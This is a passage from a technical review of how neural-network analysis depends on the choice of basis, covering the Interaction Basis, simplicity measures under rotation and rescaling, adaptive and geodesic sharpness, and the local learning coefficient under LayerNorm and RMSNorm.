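Even the maps between tokens are partly ambiguous. The same vector can be added to every unembedding vector without changing the output probabilities, so only differences within a row of EU matter. In an untied pre-norm model, the overall scale of the residual stream is also free, and changing it rescales EU.

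The entries of a trained matrix are still not random, because the native axes are partially canonical and the outlier channels are visible only in those axes. Anyone who draws a conclusion from individual entries can check it by repeating the analysis on a randomly rotated copy of the model. If the result disappears, it is about the axes that training produced rather than the function the network computes.

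### The Interaction Basis

One can look for coordinates that every equivalent model would share, instead of avoiding coordinates. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose such a set, the Interaction Basis, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They aim to describe a network without the parts of its weights that don't affect its output, hoping that what remains is easier to understand.

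The method needs two matrices for each layer. The first, G, is the average of ffᵀ over the data, where f is the column vector of the layer's activations, and it records how the activations vary. The second, M, is the average of the corresponding products of gradients, and it records how strongly the network's outputs respond to each direction. The construction then has three steps:

1. Rotate to the eigenvectors of G, drop directions in which the activations are always zero, and rescale the rest so that G becomes the identity matrix.
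2. Rotate to the eigenvectors of M, as expressed in these new coordinates, and drop directions that have no effect on the output.
3. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that its size reflects its effect on the output.

The final coordinates do not depend on the original ones, except for their signs, as long as the eigenvalues of M are all different. Suppose we apply an invertible matrix to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow. After the first step, G is the identity in both the original and the transformed network, so their activations can differ only by a rotation. The eigenvectors of M rotate in the same way, so the second step removes this rotation.

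Principal directions depend on how activations are scaled. Suppose activation a has a standard deviation of 2 and the output changes by 1 for each unit of a, while activation b has a standard deviation of 1 and the output changes by 5 for each unit of b. A ranking by variance puts a first, and *SliceGPT* would delete b. The Interaction Basis puts b first because it ranks them by effect, which is 2 for a and 5 for b. Rescaling b to a standard deviation of 10 reduces the change in output to 0.5 per unit of b. The effect of b is still 5, but b now ranks first by variance.

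Bushnaq and colleagues derive the method from an approximation of the Hessian that assumes activations and gradients are independent and layers can be treated separately. They prove that in linear networks, a version of the method makes the connections between layers diagonal, so each coordinate affects only one coordinate in the next layer. They conjecture that in nonlinear networks, the new coordinates interact more sparsely and are easier to interpret.

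Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture in *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their version measures the effect on the next layer instead of the final output, which takes less computation and gave similar results. They also drew a graph of the connections between coordinates in neighbouring layers. To see how sparse these connections were, they removed the weakest first and counted how many had to remain for the network to keep its accuracy.

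The method partly worked on two small networks, a transformer trained on modular addition and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It isolated the directions that mattered for the computation better than principal directions did, and the connections in the image classifier were sparser. On two language models, GPT-2-small and a model with a million parameters trained on TinyStories, the connections remained dense and the new coordinates were no easier to interpret than principal directions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

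Coordinates that every equivalent model shares are therefore not necessarily meaningful. The Interaction Basis has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this restriction to test the simpler hypothesis that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Under the alternative, called superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and relies on few of them being active at once. No rotation or other invertible change of coordinates could then give every feature its own axis. The negative result on language models is consistent with superposition, but it could also come from the method's approximations.

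### Splitting weights into parts

One can decompose the weights instead of the activations. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, each reading along one direction and writing along another. Rotating the stream turns these directions but leaves the effect of every part unchanged. The choice of axes therefore doesn't matter to a method that selects parts by their effect on the output, or by how few are needed for each input, but it does matter to one that favours parts with many zero entries.

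The singular value decomposition is the simplest decomposition of this kind, but it requires the parts to read along perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer has one output that reads the stream along (1, 0) and another that reads it along (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength. The first part in the singular value decomposition reads along (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two, and the second reads perpendicular to the first. Each part affects both outputs, so neither part corresponds to a single output. Many sums of rank-one parts give the same matrix, and choosing among them requires further information, such as which inputs use each part.

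## Simplicity measures under a change of basis

According to many theories of implicit regularisation, training tends to find simple solutions. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity, which researchers usually calculate from the weights. Since many settings of the weights compute the same function, a measure of the function's simplicity should give the same value for all of them, but most common measures don't.

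The two tests in the table are a rotation and a rescaling. The rotation is the coupled one from earlier sections, which rotates the residual stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The rescaling either doubles a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, or multiplies all the weights before a normalisation layer by a constant.

| Measure | Under rotation | Under rescaling |
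|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | Changes | Same |
| L1 norm | Changes | Changes |
| L2 norm | Same | Changes |
| Bits after rounding | Changes | Usually changes |
| Nuclear norm of a weight matrix | Same | Changes |
| Effective rank of a weight matrix | Same | Same if the whole matrix scales by one factor, otherwise changes |
| Sharpness | Same | Changes |
| LLC | Same | Same |

Like singular values, the nuclear norm and effective rank are more reliable when computed on a product such as W_Q W_Kᵀ than on either factor alone.

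### One feature in 1,024 dimensions

Suppose a neuron uses a unit-norm weight vector to read a single feature from a stream with 1,024 coordinates. If the feature lies along one axis, the weight vector has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. A rotation can spread the feature evenly across all the coordinates, so that every entry has magnitude 1/32. The neuron computes the same weighted sum in both cases because the stream rotates with the weights.

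| | Along an axis | Spread evenly | Typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero entries | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| L1 norm | 1 | 32 | about 25.5 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest entry | 1 | 0.031 | about 0.1 |

The feature along an axis is 32 times simpler when measured by the L1 norm, but 32 times more complex when measured by the max-norm, the size of the largest entry. The change of basis leaves the function the same, so neither number measures a property of the feature itself.

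Counting nonzero weights makes more sense as a measure of simplicity where the architecture gives each coordinate its own role, as it does for MLP neurons and vocabulary entries. In the residual stream, a low L1 norm shows that the weights line up with the coordinate axes.

Adding an L1 penalty to the loss also influences the property it is supposed to measure. The penalty is up to 32 times larger for the spread-out version, so it favours using the axes during training even if the architecture and the optimiser do not. An L2 penalty does not have this effect.

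Taking the smallest L1 norm over all rotated copies of the network removes the dependence on the axes. For one feature of length 1, the minimum is always 1. For two such features in a two-dimensional stream, it is 2 if they are perpendicular and about 2.37 if they are 60 degrees apart, so the minimum depends on the angle between the features. However, finding the best rotation in a large network is a difficult optimisation problem.

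### Counting bits

A common argument is that flat minima have short descriptions, because a weight can be stored with few digits if moving it hardly changes the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to 1990s work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. It also notes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's condition that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter. A rotation can break this condition because it refers to individual coordinates.

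If a minimum has curvature 100 along one weight's axis and 0.01 along another's, rounding the first weight in steps of 0.1 raises the loss as much as rounding the second in steps of 10. After a 45-degree rotation, both weights have a curvature of about 50, and the same rounding loss requires steps of about 0.14 for each. The product of the two steps falls from 1 to 0.02, so storing both weights over the same range takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, more bits.

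The result depends on the rounding scheme. If both weights are rounded with the same step size, the expected loss from rounding depends on the sum of the curvatures, which a rotation preserves. The number of bits then depends on the range of the values. Outliers widen that range, which is why *QuaRot* can reduce the rounding error by rotating away from the native axes.

### Weight norms before a normalisation layer

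Rotating the axes does not change the L2 norm of the weights, but rescaling the weights can change it even when the network still computes the same function. This is clearest for weights whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer, because that layer divides out their length.

The norm of such weights mostly reflects the training settings. For example, multiplying the learning rate by 16 doubles the norm at which gradient steps and weight decay balance, if the size of the gradient on the unit sphere stays the same. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing even if the function has stopped becoming more complex.

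In an untied pre-norm transformer, only the overall scale of the embedding and the matrices that write to the residual stream is uninformative in this way. Their relative sizes matter, because doubling one layer's output matrix while the others stay the same makes that layer contribute more to the stream.

### Raw sharpness can take almost any value

Researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian or by its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Rotations preserve both measures, but rescaling can change them. For the earlier loss ½(uv − 20)², the Hessian at any solution has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v², so its trace equals its largest eigenvalue. Both are 41 at (5, 4) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.2), although the product uv is 20 at both points.

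Rescaling can raise the sharpness of this model without limit, but cannot lower it below 40. For weights before a normalisation layer, however, sharpness can take any positive value, because multiplying those weights by c divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to them by c².

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this kind of argument against the idea that flatness makes minima generalise better. It also shows that rewriting a model in new coordinates can make sharp minima flat and flat minima sharp without changing the model's predictions. The argument rules out raw sharpness as a cause of generalisation, but the two could still be correlated in practice. Training does not choose each layer's scale arbitrarily, so networks trained in similar ways might have comparable scales.

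Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives an example in which flatness can't identify the better solution. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorising ReLU network has one neuron for each training example, which is active only for that example. A generalising network needs just four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers. In both, every neuron's incoming weights are proportional to a scale r and its outgoing weight to 1/r. The trace of the Hessian is

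r² + (d + 1)/r²

for both networks. With d = 10, it is 12 at r = 1 and about 100 at r = 10, whichever network one examines.

The L2 norm distinguishes the memorising network from the generalising one when both are at the same scale. With 500 training examples and r = 1, the squared norm is 46,000 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. But the generalising network has a squared norm of 120,000 at r = 100, so comparing the networks at different scales could reverse the order. Using the r that minimises each network's norm gives squared norms of about 9,500 and 14, which preserves the order and removes the ambiguity.

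Harwani also trained transformers with one or two layers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. Such networks can show grokking, in which they first memorise the training data and generalise only much later. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the largest loss within a small distance of the current weights. SAM alone produced flatter networks that still only memorised. Weight decay alone led to generalisation, and adding SAM reduced the number of passes over the data this took by up to a factor of four. The saving in computation is smaller, since each step of SAM normally needs two gradients.

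These results suggest that flatness can speed up the transition without selecting the generalising solution. They leave open whether a particular norm marks that transition. Harwani cites another study that found generalising solutions at much higher norms with a different optimiser, and limits the causal claim to AdamW and SAM.

### Correcting sharpness for symmetry

Multiplying curvature by the squared size of the weights cancels the effect of rescaling. If a weight doubles and its curvature falls to a quarter, the product stays the same. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues proposed an early measure designed to be unaffected by such changes in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Kwon and colleagues used a similar idea in adaptive sharpness (2021), which measures the largest rise in the loss when the change allowed in each weight is proportional to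 its size.

In its common element-wise form, adaptive sharpness removes the dependence on scale but introduces a dependence on the axes. For the weight vector (1, 0), it allows changes only to the first entry, because the second is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the vector is (0.71, 0.71) and both entries may change. The measure therefore includes directions after the rotation that it excluded before, although the network still computes the same function.

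da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation poorly in transformers because it corrects for too few symmetries. It handles rescaling, but not the invertible changes of coordinates inside attention heads. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all the equivalent settings as a single point.

In the model with two numbers, one version of their method measures the squared size of a change as

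(δu/u)² + (δv/v)²

which stays the same if u doubles and v halves. For matrices, the inverse of UᵀU takes the place of 1/u², and likewise for V. A second version multiplies each change by the size of the other factor, giving v²(δu)² + u²(δv)². Both ignore changes that only move the weights along a symmetry. The method then searches along geodesics, which are the equivalent of straight lines in this curved geometry. Approximating the geodesics by straight lines recovers existing adaptive measures.

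Da Silva and colleagues compared the measures on three groups of models. For each measure, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. For the diagonal networks, the gap was the test loss. A positive correlation means that flatter models generalise better.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, own-factor version | Geodesic, other-factor version |
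|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks, sparse regression | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correction strengthened the correlation in every group, but on ImageNet the sign is the opposite of what the flat-minimum theory predicts. The correlation there is −0.71, which means the sharper model had the smaller gap in about 86 per cent of pairs. For BERT, the flatter model had the smaller gap in at most 69 per cent of pairs. Da Silva and colleagues don't know why the sign changes, and acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction. One wouldn't know which sign to expect on a new task.

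All the transformers were fine-tuned from two pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't show how the measure would perform across architectures or pretraining runs. Da Silva and colleagues also consider adaptive sharpness more suitable for layers outside attention. Any part of the measure they calculate element by element can still change when the residual stream rotates.

Other recent papers disagree about whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that it is, using relative flatness, a measure unaffected by rescaling neurons and by orthogonal transformations. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that sharper solutions can appear when models generalise better, and that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

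Harwani objects that relative flatness still depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2, and multiplying its weights by 5 raises the score to 10. The predicted class stays the same, but the curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the score falls by a factor of about 2,300. Relative flatness multiplies curvature by the squared weights, which restores only a factor of 25, so the classifier still looks about 90 times flatter. The rescaling changes the probabilities, so it isn't a symmetry of the loss, but its effect on relative flatness matters if one judges generalisation by accuracy.

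Combining sharpness with the norm avoids part of the problem. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive a bound on the test loss after adding random noise of size σ to the weights. One term grows with σ² times the sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, and another with the squared norm divided by σ². Doubling the length of the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples their squared norm and divides the sharpness by four. If σ doubles too, both terms stay the same. Rotation also leaves the norm and the trace unchanged, so the bound has no preferred axes.

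The bound applies to an idealised learner whose solution has a lower norm and sharpness than a transformer without LayerNorm that Lintilhac and Shaikh construct by hand. In one case with 20 binary inputs, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, but only after they estimate one term by experiment. The fully theoretical version needs about two billion.

### The local learning coefficient

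The local learning coefficient, or LLC, comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent parameters. Let θ* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than L(θ*) + ε. Bushnaq and colleagues give the definition as

λ = lim_(ε→0) ε · d log V(ε) / dε

If V is proportional to a power of ε, then λ is the exponent. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly as the allowed loss falls.

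Suppose two weights have the loss (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5)². The low-loss region is a strip along the line of solutions, with a width proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½. If the data fixed both weights, the region would be an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and the LLC would be 1. In general, if N_free of N parameters can vary without affecting the loss and the others each contribute a quadratic term, then

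λ = ½(N − N_free)

The formula can fail where the loss is flatter than a quadratic. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the interval where the loss is below ε has length proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼. The Hessian is zero at w = 0, so the formula would give an LLC of 0.

The LLC does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near the solution, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so log V shifts by only a bounded amount. Because log ε falls without limit, the power of ε stays the same. Rotations, rescalings and the invertible matrices inside attention heads are all changes of this kind. In the model with product uv = 20, the LLC is ½ at both (5, 4) and (100, 0.2), although the sharpness at these points differs by a factor of more than 200.

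This invariance also means the LLC can't detect preferred axes. A transformer with large outlier channels has the same LLC as a rotated copy without them.

A low LLC can come from the architecture as well as from the learned function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) attributes part of the degeneracy that symmetries create in two-layer networks to the representation rather than the predictor. The rotations of a 1,280-wide stream provide 818,560 free directions, which lower the upper limit on the LLC by 409,280 for every typical solution. Comparing raw LLCs between architectures can therefore mislead, even though the LLC passes both tests in the table.

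Bushnaq and colleagues identify further problems for real networks. The definition assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which large models seldom reach. If the loss is above its lowest possible value, the region can include different functions that have the same average loss. They propose replacing the training loss with the average squared difference between the outputs of the original network and those of the altered one. This behavioural loss is zero at the trained weights and stays zero only if the outputs on the training data are unchanged.

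Bushnaq and colleagues also propose stopping at a small loss ε instead of taking the limit. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the coefficient is about 0.25 at a loss of 1, where the fourth power dominates, and about 0.50 at a loss of 10⁻⁸, where the quadratic term dominates. The change occurs around a loss of 0.0001. Which value is relevant depends on how large a difference in behaviour counts as noise, and they leave that choice open.

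An estimate of the LLC can change with the coordinates even when the true LLC does not. The usual method follows a random walk near the trained weights, with equal noise on every weight and a pull back towards the start. Rotating the weights doesn't affect the noise or the pull, but rescaling them does, which can change the estimate.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) calculates how the choice of normalisation affects the LLC of the next layer. If that layer has d inputs, m outputs and no biases, its LLC is md/2 when the inputs span all d dimensions. LayerNorm lowers this by m/2, while RMSNorm leaves it unchanged.

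The proof uses LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which makes the d coordinates always sum to zero when there are no gains or offset. Adding the same number to all d weights of one output therefore adds that number times zero, which leaves the output unchanged. Each of the m outputs has one such free direction, and each direction lowers the LLC by ½. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a sphere, and if the data cover enough of it, no fixed linear combination of the coordinates is always zero, so there are no such free directions.

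At width 768, the reduction is one part in 768. For an MLP layer with 3,072 outputs, the LLC falls from 1,179,648 to 1,178,112. This reduction alone is too small to suggest that LayerNorm models learn noticeably simpler functions. Restricting the data to any other hyperplane through the origin would reduce the LLC by the same amount.

Chun tested the prediction with single linear layers trained to copy a random layer of the same shape. With 4 outputs, LayerNorm lowered the estimated LLC by about 2 for input widths from 6 to 18, as predicted, and RMSNorm barely changed it. With 10 outputs, the predicted drop was 5, but the median estimate was 3.7, with results clustering near 3 and between 7 and 8. Chun attributes the mismatch to the estimator failing. Language models have far larger layers, so confirming the effect in them would require a much better method.

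A related test compared inputs on a flat surface with inputs on surfaces curved in different ways. Only the flat surface lowered the LLC, by 2.11 against a predicted 2. In theory, adding any bump to the flat surface should restore the full LLC. When Chun added a narrow bump, however, the estimated LLC hardly changed until the bump was large, because few data points fell on it.

The theorem covers single linear layers with squared loss. In a deep network, the free directions still exist, because changing the weights along them leaves the layer's output unchanged. The LLC of the whole network is therefore at most half the number of remaining parameters. Chun conjectures that the exact reduction of m/2 also holds for each normalised layer when all other weights are fixed, but has not tested this in a multi-layer model.

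If LayerNorm adds a learned offset, the next layer's inputs may lie on a hyperplane that misses the origin. The LLC then falls only if that layer has biases, which can cancel the constant contribution. Chun shows the same effect for inputs that sum to one, as softmax outputs do. The estimated LLC fell by 2.26 with biases, compared with a predicted drop of 2, and did not fall without them.

### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

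An invariant measure can help identify simple functions, but it does not explain why training finds them. Ard Louis, Chris Mingard and colleagues attribute this mainly to the map from weights to functions. They argue that simple functions occupy much more of weight space than complex ones, so most procedures that fit the data will arrive at a simple function. Others emphasise the path the optimiser takes.

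The map alone can favour some functions, even before training starts. For example, a single weight drawn from a standard Gaussian lies within 0.1 of zero about 8 per cent of the time, while the product of two such weights lies that close to zero about 22 per cent of the time.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested the idea in 2018 by drawing random weights for small networks with seven binary inputs. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed, and found that simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. In 2020, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the probability that training finds a function with the probability that random weights compute it, given that the function fits the training data. The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated, and the researchers concluded that the choice of optimiser has a smaller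 effect than the probability under random weights.

Singular learning theory makes a similar prediction for an ideal Bayesian learner, which compares solutions by their total loss over n examples plus λ log n, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). With a million examples, an LLC that is lower by 100 offsets about 1,380 nats of extra total loss, or 0.0014 nats per example. But gradient descent and Adam do not sample from the Bayesian posterior, so the theory predicts which solutions they will find only if they behave approximately as if they did.

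Under the map view, the stream's axes do not affect which function is chosen. In a symmetric architecture, randomly sampled Gaussian weights that fit the data would almost never have the outlier channels that appear under Adam, for the same reason that equivariant training would almost never produce them. Adam-trained weights are therefore not typical of such a random sample.

The view could still hold as a claim about functions. Kaul and colleagues removed the outliers from their models and perplexity barely changed, so the outliers need not make the learned functions better or simpler. Singh's rotated twins learned different functions, but two random samples would also differ, and the twins had nearly the same accuracy.

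Average differences between optimisers are harder to explain with the map view. Singh's matrix-sensing experiment used the same model, data and starting distribution for every optimiser, so the map alone cannot account for the large differences in recovery error. But the starting weights were very small, which strengthens the effect of the optimiser's path, and the differences in accuracy between Singh's transformers were much smaller. How much the optimiser contributes may therefore depend on the problem.

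Basis-dependence raises a different problem for the optimiser view. If Adam minimises some measure R, then R must generally depend on the axes, as the max-norm does in linear classification. Minimising R therefore partly selects among copies of the same function, such as the two versions of the feature in 1,024 dimensions, and need not favour simpler functions. Gradient descent's preference for low rank does not help explain Adam's results either, because it disappeared under Adam in Singh's experiments.

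Harwani's grokking experiments show how hard the two views are to separate. The transformers memorised without weight decay and generalised with it. One can count weight decay as part of the training procedure, but an L2 penalty also corresponds to a Gaussian distribution over the weights, which belongs to the map view. Rotating the weights can't distinguish these interpretations, because weight decay applies equally in every direction.

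A more direct test would be to train the same architecture from many seeds with Adam, OrthoAdam and gradient descent, and stop each run at the same training loss. If the map determines which functions training finds, each function should appear about equally often under all three. If Adam's axes matter, the frequencies under Adam and OrthoAdam should differ.
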